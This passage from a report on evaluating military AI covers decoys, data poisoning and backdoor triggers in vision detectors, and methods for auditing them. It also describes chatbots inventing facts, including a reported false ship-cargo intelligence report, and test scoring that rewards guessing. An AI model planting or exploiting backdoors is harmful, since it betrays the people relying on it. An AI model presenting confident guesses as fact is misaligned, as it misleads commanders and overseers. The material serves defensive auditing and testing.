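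The RAND team concludes that a fusion system should match each new detection to objects it is already tracking, whatever their current labels. This would also help against adversarial patches. If a camera labeled a truck "building" for two seconds, the system would still track it as a moving object with a radar echo, and the conflict between the label and the track could prompt an analyst to look.

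### Decoys and false targets

RAND's conclusion covers only attacks that hide real targets. Zhang and colleagues left attacks that use false targets for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. These attacks produce false alarms, and the researchers expected that enough false targets could overwhelm the people who check detections, forcing the defender to ignore the AI system.

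A decoy can work without exploiting any weakness specific to neural networks. If a dummy launcher has the right shape, a network that labels it a launcher has recognised the shape correctly, and an analyst looking at the same image may also take it for a launcher. But if a computed pattern causes a network to label a lorry as a launcher, a person who checks the photograph will probably still see a lorry. Human review is therefore a much better defence against computed patterns than against good replicas.

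A few hundred decoys can make most alarms false, even if the system meets a very strict false-alarm requirement on ordinary vehicles. In the earlier launcher example, a million vehicles included 100 real launchers, and the system caught 95 of them. Suppose it never reports an ordinary lorry, but the opponent sets out 500 dummies and the system reports 95% of those too. The operator receives 95 real alarms and 475 false ones, so only one in six is real.

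In November 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces had set up fake firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision (*росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ*). Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, says the danger is that an AI system will mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. Neither report establishes how often this happens.

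Other decoys are meant to fool people. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian forces were placing easily visible dummy launchers near much better hidden real ones to deceive drone operators. The same dummies might also fool a detector, but their success against people would not show that. Measuring their effect on automated recognition would require knowing how many decoys the software examined and how many it reported as real. No such figures from Ukraine seem to be public.

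Combining sensors helps against a dummy that looks right only on camera. A wooden launcher may have the wrong radar echo, give off no engine heat and send no radio signals. But an opponent who controls the scene can supply some of what is missing. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening. A dummy vehicle with matching radio traffic could produce the same false target on two sensors, and a fusion system might then report it with more confidence than either sensor alone would justify.

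The RAND team notes that a defender can use decoys it has discovered as training data. This works if the decoys have a visible flaw, such as wheels that never sink into mud. If a decoy and a real launcher look the same at the sensor's resolution, retraining cannot teach a model to tell them apart. The defender then needs a closer image, another sensor or a record of whether the object has ever moved. Testers should therefore include decoys of varying quality and report the share mistaken for targets separately from the ordinary false-alarm rate. They should also give the same images to analysts to find out which decoys the analysts would catch.

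## Auditing training data and acquired models for poisoning

When a defender retrains a detector on images of an opponent's vehicles and decoys, the opponent gains some influence over what the network learns and can use it to poison the data. Poisoning is deliberate, so an out-of-date target database doesn't count. By poisoning the data, the opponent can choose a weakness in advance instead of having to find one that training happened to leave, as it would when designing an adversarial patch for a finished network.

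### How poison gets in

An attacker could poison a model through public image sets. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten sets that list web addresses, with a caption or name for each picture. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the pictures that later users receive. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each set, and older sets were generally easier to poison. The buyer could not have changed the captions. The team knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

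Armed forces have reasons to use such data anyway. Building a military detector without public images or pretrained networks is extremely slow and sometimes impossible, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

Contractors and employees who label images can also change labels directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. If the reports are right, even junior staff can sabotage training.

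A pretrained network may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. According to *TrojAI*, IARPA's page on the programme it ran, a backdoor could survive when a developer adapts the network to a new task. An attacker with access to the network can also alter its weights without touching the training data, so the network may have a backdoor even if the images supplied with it are clean.

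Finally, an opponent can stage scenes for the defender's cameras. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that it could attach patches to vehicles or buildings it expects the defender to photograph. This requires no access to the defender's computers. The opponent does not control the labels, but it can still create a misleading association. If it always parks its launchers beside the same kind of shed, a network may learn to recognize the shed instead of the launchers, and miss the launchers when they move in wartime.

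### What an attacker can achieve

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy in general. Targeted poisoning causes an error on a particular input, such as one photograph of one ship, without the attacker having to alter that input. Backdoor poisoning causes an error on any suitable input that contains the attacker's trigger. Backdoors probably suit an opponent best, because the opponent can paint a trigger on a vehicle but can rarely predict the exact image a sensor will record.

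Attacks also differ in whether the labels stay correct. Suppose an attacker wants a yellow square to make a network label tanks as trucks. The attacker could simply add the square to pictures of tanks and change their labels to "truck". In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead adds the square only to pictures of real trucks. The network learns to treat the square as evidence for "truck", so a square on a tank may later outweigh the evidence that the vehicle is a tank. Checking the training labels would not reveal this attack, because the trucks are labelled correctly.

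A backdoored network can pass an ordinary accuracy test because the test images do not contain the trigger. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training images show tanks with a yellow square and the label "truck". A network that ignores the square is penalised heavily on those images during training, and it can reduce the penalty by learning to answer "truck" for a tank with a yellow square while answering as before on the other 99,000 images. Zhao and colleagues point out that large networks have enough capacity to memorise such exceptions. Even if five of 5,000 test images contained the square, the backdoor would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

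The trigger therefore has to be rare in normal use. In IARPA's example, a network distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but a backdoor makes it label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

Physical objects can trigger a backdoor. At the Johns Hopkins laboratory, Drenkow and colleagues trained a common object detector to label a person as a teddy bear when a bull's-eye pattern appeared with them. The detector identified objects correctly when the pattern was absent or next to anything other than a person. Drenkow and colleagues do not give a success rate, so the demonstration does not show how reliably the trigger works.

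### The TNO test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues measured success rates on military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 vehicles, each classed as a civilian car, military truck or military tank. They blended a colourful patch into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels of the vehicles in those images to "military truck". They trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on this data and tested them on images with and without the patch.

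The table shows the most successful of nine patch sizes for each share of poisoned data. The F1 score combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real objects found, and is low if either is low.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 score on clean images in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
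| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

With 30% of the data poisoned, the attack failed more often than it succeeded, and performance on clean images fell by about 15 points. A developer would notice such a drop only by testing on correctly labelled images. If the test images were a random sample of the same poisoned collection, about 30% of them would also carry the attacker's labels.

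Even the success rates in the table may have little to do with the patch. In many cases, the detectors labelled vehicles as military trucks at least as often without the patch as with it. Training on so many wrong labels could cause that by itself. The team tried 20% poisoning to separate the two effects, but the attack then succeeded at most 10% of the time. They suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors. Testers should therefore report the error rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. If a detector labels 39% of vehicles as trucks with the patch and 38% without it, the patch adds only one percentage point.

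The dataset is also small, and most of its pictures show large vehicles photographed from the ground. The team inserted the patches digitally and does not know whether physical ones would have the same effect.

### Attacks that need less poison

Attacks on other tasks have worked with far less poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to the roughly 600,000 used to train a face-recognition network, or 0.008%. The network then recognised more than 90% of faces with the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network or the other training images, so one dishonest member of a data-collection team could have done it. A pair of reading glasses could also serve as a physical trigger.

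More recent attacks also leave the labels correct. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the attacks succeeded 90–94% of the time.

Detectors may be harder to poison than these classifiers because they also have to locate objects, but the TNO result does not show that detectors in general are hard to poison. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a different type of detector on everyday photographs with a 50-pixel patch in the top-left corner. When test images had the patch at the same place and size, the attack succeeded 76% or 87% of the time, depending on how the researchers had inserted it.

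In a separate test with patches of 10 to 40 pixels, the team moved the trigger to 144 positions across the image, and the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. A trigger that works in only one corner is of little use to an opponent who cannot choose where a vehicle appears in the frame. The attack worked much better across the whole image when the team used an ordinary mug as the trigger, photographed it from several angles and inserted it at many sizes and positions during training. The TNO figures therefore offer an army little reassurance, because they reflect the weakness of one attack method.

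### Triggers that hide, add or flood

A backdoor can make a detector do more than mislabel an object. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues also trained detectors to respond to a trigger by deleting an object from the output, moving it, or adding one that does not exist. In one example, a detector misses a zebra with a patch on it but finds the other zebras in the image. The same kinds of backdoor could make a detector miss one launcher in a convoy or report a launcher in an empty field.

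Another kind of trigger makes the detector report many objects that are not there. A detector usually produces many overlapping boxes for each object, and a final step called non-maximum suppression compares them and keeps the best. In the worst case, twice as many boxes require four times as many comparisons. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) exploited this in a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. They added bursts of false events to 5% to 20% of the training frames, which showed city driving, and labelled those frames with dense clusters of nonexistent objects.

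With the strongest trigger, the detector produced about 10,500 candidate boxes, and the suppression step took 6.66 milliseconds instead of 0.165, roughly 40 times as long. That step removed most of the phantom boxes, so an operator would see few extra false alarms. The main harm is delay, which was modest here, as total processing time rose from 42.6 to 49.5 milliseconds. But on a small onboard computer, the attack raised the minimum processor load from 53% to 75%, leaving less capacity for other tasks.

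The team also tested STRIP, a standard screening method that blends each input with others and looks for answers that stay suspiciously stable. It did little better than guessing. Counting candidate boxes and measuring processing time would be a better check for this attack, and accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the delay.

### How TrojAI looked for backdoors

TrojAI, which started work in 2020, aimed to detect backdoors in finished networks whose training data the buyer may never have seen. The test teams trained 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

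In weight analysis, an analyst checks a network's weights for unusual statistical patterns without running the network on any images. The analyst can train many clean and backdoored networks of the same design, record statistics for each layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks when such reference networks are available. In a large network, the few changes that create a backdoor are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

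Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target label t, the software searches for one small change δ that makes many clean images receive that label:

min over δ of {average of L(θ, x + δ, t) + λ · size(δ)}

Here x is a clean image, θ the network's weights, L the training penalty, and λ a number that sets how strongly the search favours small changes. Suppose it takes a patch of about 400 pixels to make the network give images any of nine labels, but only 20 pixels to make it label them "truck". The 20-pixel patch is then a likely trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger networks, but it needs much more computing power.

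A search across all images for a single small patch can miss some triggers. Some TrojAI triggers worked only on one class of object, at one position or in one colour. Others changed the colours of the whole picture, as a photo filter does, so there was no patch to find.

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Searching for a trigger closely resembles searching for an adversarial patch, so it can find a pattern that makes a clean network misclassify inputs. A badly trained network may also repeatedly give the same wrong label without having a backdoor. The test teams made their networks accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial inputs to reduce false positives, but the problem persisted.

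Some networks also develop what the programme called "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from the training data, like the gravel under the tanks. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts as if they were planted triggers. If a patch reliably makes trucks look like launchers, that is a reason not to field the network, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

The even mix of clean and backdoored networks also makes an alarm more likely to be right in the programme's tests than in practice. Suppose software catches 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the networks have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms are right. If only one in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% are right, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sabotage.

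Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Repair methods can weaken a backdoor, but the model's owner cannot be sure it is gone. Reese and colleagues also describe large language models as an unsolved case, because the number of possible text triggers is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a fixed phrase.

Researchers ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors miss some kinds of trigger, so they cannot rule out such attacks.

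### Auditing provenance and sampling the data

Because every detection method misses something, an audit should start by establishing where each image, label and pretrained network came from and who has handled it since. Auditors can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers of image sets distribute these hashes so that users can reject any picture that has changed since the publisher listed it. Six of the ten sets they studied now include hashes.

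A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. It does not protect against a scene that an opponent staged before the photograph was taken, or a label that was wrong from the start. Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resizing.

The next step is to inspect a random sample. If 0.1% of images are poisoned, the chance that 3,000 random images include at least one is

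1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The rule of three applies here too, but the inspector also has to recognise the poisoned image. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT* with 48 professional annotators and 16 kinds of attack. Each annotator checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The last column of the table below applies their results to the sample of 3,000.

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed | Chance of recognising at least one in the sample |
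|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8% | 94% |
| Image and label | 11% | 93% |
| Image only | Over 86% | At most 34% |

The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images. In a sample of 3,000, that would be about 270 false alarms, compared with an average of three poisoned images. Annotators might do better with sharp photographs of vehicles than with these tiny pictures, and worse with radar images.

Random sampling is good at finding heavy poisoning. If 20% of images have a visible patch, as in the lightest attack in the TNO study, a random sample of 14 images will include at least one of them with 95% probability. If only 0.008% of images are poisoned, as in the face-recognition attack, the sample would need about 36,000 images to reach the same probability.

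Auditors can find poisoned images much more easily if they sample each source separately. Suppose all the poisoned images in the 0.1% example came from one contractor, who supplied 2% of the data. Then 5% of that contractor's images are poisoned, and a random sample of 59 of the contractor's images has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. This is another reason to keep records of who supplied and labelled each image.

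### Screening images automatically

Software can check every image, including those that no person has time to inspect. Liezenga and colleagues developed AutoDetect to find patches using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild an unusual patch badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over squares of 25 by 25 pixels and flags an image if the error in its worst square is unusually high compared with the errors in a set of clean images.

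On the military-vehicle images, AutoDetect's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.941, compared with 0.902 for the best competing method and 0.5 for guessing. The patch was exactly the size of the squares, which helped AutoDetect. On a set of everyday photographs, it scored 0.965 for a patch of this size but 0.503 for one of 10 by 10 pixels, hardly better than guessing. The team's most successful attack on YOLOv10 with 30% poisoning used a 10-by-10 patch. This is a reason to doubt their suggestion that such small patches may not matter, although the wrong labels may explain the attack's success. AutoDetect is also designed to find only visible patches, so the team expects it to do poorly against other kinds of poisoning.

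The AUROC does not show how many clean images the software would flag at a useful threshold. But false alarms are much less harmful here than in targeting. Removing a few per cent of clean images usually makes little difference, unless they include most of the pictures of a rare launcher.

Many screening tools also need a completely clean reference set. AutoDetect's military test used 99 reference images, few enough for people to check carefully. But Zeng and colleagues found that one poisoned image among 100 reference images reduced another tool's detection rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. Their own method looks for a clean subset by splitting the data so that a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. This relies on poisoned images following different patterns from clean ones. In their tests, the method selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks.

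A newer method by Han and colleagues also uses known poisoned images. It starts with 22 checked CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network measures how similar each remaining image is to these, and the software removes the image if its similarity to the poisoned examples outweighs its similarity to the clean ones. Against targeted attacks that left the labels correct, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. A competing method that suppressed one of the attacks equally well had to discard about 40%.

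The results were weaker against backdoors. After cleaning and retraining, the four attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time. Someone also has to find and confirm the first two poisoned images, which is hard when professional inspectors miss most poisoned images.

### Inspecting the model and retraining

The auditor next inspects the model, which may be the main check available if the network arrived without its training data. Weight analysis requires clean networks of the same design, but trigger inversion does not. Finding triggers that work on only one class requires a separate search for each ordered pair of labels, so ten labels require 90 searches instead of ten. If computing power is limited, the auditor can start with the pairs that would hide a launcher or make a harmless vehicle look like one.

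Auditors should then test any suspicious pattern on new images, using other patterns of the same size as controls. If only the reconstructed pattern makes the network classify lorries as launchers, the network has a serious weakness, whether or not someone planted it. Auditors should also test real markings that an opponent could easily use, such as unit badges, coloured panels and tarpaulins.

If the audit finds convincing evidence of poisoning, the safest remedy is to remove the suspect images and train a new network, starting from random weights or from a pretrained network with a separate and better-documented origin. Training the old network further might leave the backdoor in place. The defender should keep the removed images, because they may show what an opponent is trying to do.

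Retraining works only if little or no poison remains. Chen and colleagues needed only five images to create a backdoor tied to a single picture, so if a screen finds 480 of 500 poisoned images, the 20 it misses may still be enough. The retrained network therefore needs a test with the known trigger as well as an ordinary accuracy test. If 300 independent images with the trigger never produce the error the attacker wanted, the attack success rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result does not apply to triggers the auditor has not found.

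New images can be poisoned, so each retraining needs its own audit. Auditing is hardest in wartime, when a team may retrain overnight on pictures of an opponent's vehicles, as Maven's developers did in 2022. Even then, the team could check hashes and inspect 59 random images from each new source. The inspection would probably reveal a visible patch or changed labels if they affected at least 5% of that source's images.

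## Checking what language and image-language models report

A language model that summarises a detector's results can add a vehicle that was never there, even if the detector labelled every vehicle in the image correctly. Image-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can make the same mistake when they describe a scene. Testing the detector doesn't reveal these errors because they occur after it has finished.

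### Two errors called hallucination

A detector that reports a launcher in an empty field has produced an ordinary false alarm, though engineers sometimes call this a hallucination. The detector gives a box, a label and a score, so an operator can look at the pixels inside the box, and testers can count how often false alarms happen.

A generative model, which builds its answer word by word, can present as fact a claim that its input and sources do not support. A sentence such as "two launchers left the depot overnight" does not come with a box marking the evidence in an image, so a reader has to find the record that should support it, and that record may not exist.

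Testers need to measure both whether the sources support a model's statements and whether those statements are true. If no source mentions a ship's cargo and a model writes that the ship carries machine tools, the model has hallucinated, even if the guess is right. A model that accurately repeats an agent's mistaken report has not hallucinated, but it still gives the commander a false statement.

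### Why language models invent

A language model uses the softmax formula to give a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The first stage of training heavily penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the word that came next in a real document. This teaches the model many facts, but no step checks whether a new sentence is true.

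Suppose a shipping file gives a container's number but not its contents. After the words "the container holds", a model might score "machine" at 30%, "spare" at 20% and "unknown" at 2%, because shipping documents usually name the contents. The most likely words all lead to a fluent sentence about cargo that the file doesn't mention. The model then chooses later words to fit the one it picked, so it can add convincing details to a guess.

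Isolated facts are the hardest for a model to get right, because it cannot work them out from a pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. A ship's cargo on a particular voyage is also an isolated fact, and it may not be in the training data at all.

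Later training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when

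p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models on hard factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates are out of date, but a buyer who compares models by accuracy alone can still pick the one that guesses more.

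### Why image-language models report objects that usually occur together

An image-language model converts a picture into lists of numbers and predicts each word of its answer from those numbers and the preceding words. It has learned from captions that runways often appear with aircraft and launch pads with launchers. If the picture is unclear, these associations can determine the answer.

As a simplified example, suppose nine out of ten training pictures of launch pads include a launcher, so the odds of a launcher are 9 to 1 before the model takes account of the new image. If the blurred pixels favour an empty pad by 3 to 1, the combined odds are still 3 to 1 that a launcher is there. With a sharper image that favours an empty pad by 100 to 1, the probability of a launcher falls to about 8%. Small objects in satellite images cover few pixels, so this error can easily occur with them. The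 error is also most likely where it does the most harm, since an empty pad may be the first sign that an opponent has moved its launchers.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They took 500 everyday photographs and asked models yes-or-no questions about objects that were present and objects that were not. They chose the absent objects in three ways. Their accuracy figures for InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, work out at these rates:

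| How the researchers chose the absent object | Share of questions wrongly answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| At random | 18% |
| From the most common objects in the whole set | 30% |
| From objects that often appear with those in the picture | 51% |

The model answered "yes" for 95% of the objects that were present, so it was not guessing. Among absent objects, it did far worse on those that would have fitted the scene. Later models have scored much better on this test, and everyday photographs are unlike satellite images, so the 51% is a poor guide to how a current military system would perform. The comparison between the rows is more useful, because a tester who asks only about random objects will get a reassuring result even if the model often reports plausible objects that are absent, such as a fuel truck on an airfield.

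Testers can pair satellite images of occupied launch pads with images of empty ones, at the same sites and resolutions, and ask the same question about each. They should report the share of "yes" answers for each group. They can also cover the pad with a grey square, much as Shaya blanked out the vehicles in radar images. If the model still reports a launcher, it is relying on the surroundings or the wording of the question.

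Testers can also ask the model to describe images, because yes-or-no questions don't show what it adds to a description. They can then count the objects in each description and calculate the share that are not in the image. If 200 descriptions mention 1,000 objects and 80 of those are not there, the rate is 8% per object. But if those 80 are spread over 60 descriptions, 30% of the descriptions contain an invented object, which is the figure an analyst who reads whole descriptions needs.

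### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear-weapons programme. The report was false, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September). They attributed their account to four people familiar with the episode.

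The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) traces that intelligence to the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a second use of AI, in which the analyst had it write up these findings in the usual format for intelligence reports. The familiar format apparently made the result look like conventional intelligence work, and a war already under way may have made it easier to believe.

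The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage in which two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. Officials, rather than the analyst who had used the chatbot, caught the mistake. Shortly before the operation, they looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the boarding.

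One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is one person's judgement of what boarding the ship would have led to. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and did not specify where it was going. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, also gave no immediate comment. Many outlets ran the story, but these accounts all draw on CNN's reporting, so they do not make it more certain.

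It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the nuclear connection, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, or linked an intercept about one cargo to a ship carrying another. Each mistake would need a different technical fix. It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so using an approved system might not have prevented the error.

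Such cargoes are so rare that analysts would face the base-rate problem again if they routinely used chatbots to screen ships. If a chatbot screened 10,000 ships, one of which carried nuclear components, and wrongly reported such components on one in every 1,000 harmless ships, it would produce about ten false reports and at most one true one. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying their AI systems' output, so the chance of catching the false reports would depend on which office received them.

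### The Air Force's attack-planning experiments

The US Air Force has measured how often AI tools propose attacks that would not work. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build software that chooses a weapon system to destroy an identified target.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. By the calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software was 400 times as fast per option. But some of its options were not viable, and the errors were subtle. He gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, according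 to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

The general's example is an omission rather than a hallucination, that headline's term for the errors. The weapon and the target both exist, and every statement in the plan could be true, but the plan leaves out the weather. Tracing each statement to a source would not catch this, so someone who knows the weapon also has to check for what is missing.

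The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable. It reported that the software was as accurate as the human teams, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because human plans contain errors too.

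Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a reviewer would need two and a half hours to check all 300 at 30 seconds each. Human staff could write about 28 plans in that time. The software's speed helps only if it can rank its options well enough for people to check just a few.

The Air Force does not seem to have issued a formal correction to these results. The nearest thing is the third experiment, held in September 2025, in which American, British and Canadian personnel planned operations across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. In an official account published in January 2026, Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

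| | Time to produce options | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best AI tool | Under a minute | 97% |

The comparison was hard on the people, so the reversal may be less complete than it looks. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained that the organisers deliberately gave the people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. The people forgot or misremembered parts of them, while the developers of the winning tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form their software could use, which there may be no time to do in a real crisis. The 97% is also the best tool's result, and Ohlund said that none of the six company tools was ready for operational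 use.

The third experiment does not show that developers have fixed the mistake about cloud. The simulation could not fully include weather in any of the experiments, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, but the account doesn't state how many outputs they checked. If the team had checked 300 and would have recognised every hallucination, the rule of three would put the true rate at no more than 1%, with 95% confidence. These figures are now more than a year old, and the tools have probably changed. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a further DASH exercise had ended by September 2026, this time on joint battle management by the Air Force and Space Force.

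### What retrieval and citations fix

The tools in the third experiment had a small set of documents that people had checked, an advantage the ship's analyst may not have had. According to Breaking Defense, instructing a model to base its answers on such a set is a well-attested way to reduce hallucination.

Retrieval applies the same idea to larger collections. Software searches a database for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it retained from training, and it can use documents written later. If it also cites a passage for each statement, a reader can check the statement against the passage.

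Several kinds of error remain:

| What can still go wrong | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passage does not exist | An invented report number | Software that looks up every citation |
| The passage exists but does not support the statement | The manifest lists "pumps" and the summary has "centrifuge pumps" | A person who reads the passage |
| Each passage is right but the conclusion is not | An intercept about one ship, joined to the manifest of another | An analyst who checks that both concern the same ship |
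| The source is wrong or out of date | A map that still shows a school as part of a military base | A newer, independent record |
| The search missed a document | A later message that corrects the first | A separate search for contrary evidence |

Only the first check is easy to automate fully. Another model can screen for the second kind of error, but it may misread the passage in the same way. The chatbot in the ship case reportedly drew on open sources and government databases, so access to real documents did not prevent the false conclusion. Citations might have made the report more persuasive to a reader who did not open them.

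Small error rates also add up over a long report. If each of 20 statements has a 98% chance of being supported, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About one report in three would therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. A supplier's figure of "98% of statements supported" is a lower standard than a commander's requirement for a report without inventions.

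### Tracing a report back to its evidence

The analyst first has to divide the report into separate statements and find a primary record for each. A primary record is the original image, intercept or document, rather than a summary of it. Each statement should also carry a mark that shows whether it is an observation or an inference. A report on a ship might, hypothetically, break down like this:

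| Statement | Kind | Record to open |
|---|---|---|
| The ship left port on 3 April | Observation | Port log and the ship's position signals |
| The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps | Observation | The manifest itself |
| Pumps of this model can be used to enrich uranium | Technical judgement | The maker's specification, read by a specialist |
| The pumps are for a weapons programme | Inference | Evidence about the buyer |

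A summary that combines these into "the ship is carrying pumps for a weapons programme" presents the last line as if it were as well supported as the first. The manifest also shows only what the shipper declared, so it can support the statement that the ship's papers list 40 pumps, but not the statement that 40 pumps are on board.

If no record turns up, the statement should be cut from the report or kept only as a question. Asking the chatbot for its source is not enough, because it can invent a source as easily as a fact. Asking the same question ten times is a quick extra test. If the cargo changes from one answer to the next, the answers are probably guesses, but a model can also repeat the same mistake ten times.

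Machine-written text needs a label that survives copying and reformatting. In the ship case, the second use of AI made the chatbot's conclusion look like human analysis to readers, and officials learned of its origin only when they investigated. AI will soon help with almost every report, so readers will ignore a general notice that it was used. A label on each passage is more useful if it records the model and version, the question, the documents retrieved, and whether a person has checked the passage against those documents.

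Labels also prevent circular reporting, in which one claim seems to have several sources because each has copied another. Suppose an unlabelled machine-written report enters a database. The next analyst's chatbot retrieves and cites it, so there are now two reports of nuclear components on the ship. A third system may count them as confirmation. Software can exclude machine-written text from the evidence for a claim only if it can identify that text.

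If a claim could lead to the use of force, a second analyst should examine the primary records without having seen the model's output. This avoids automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The request to the second analyst also shouldn't reveal the first analyst's conclusion, so "What is this ship carrying?" is better than "Can you confirm that these are nuclear components?"

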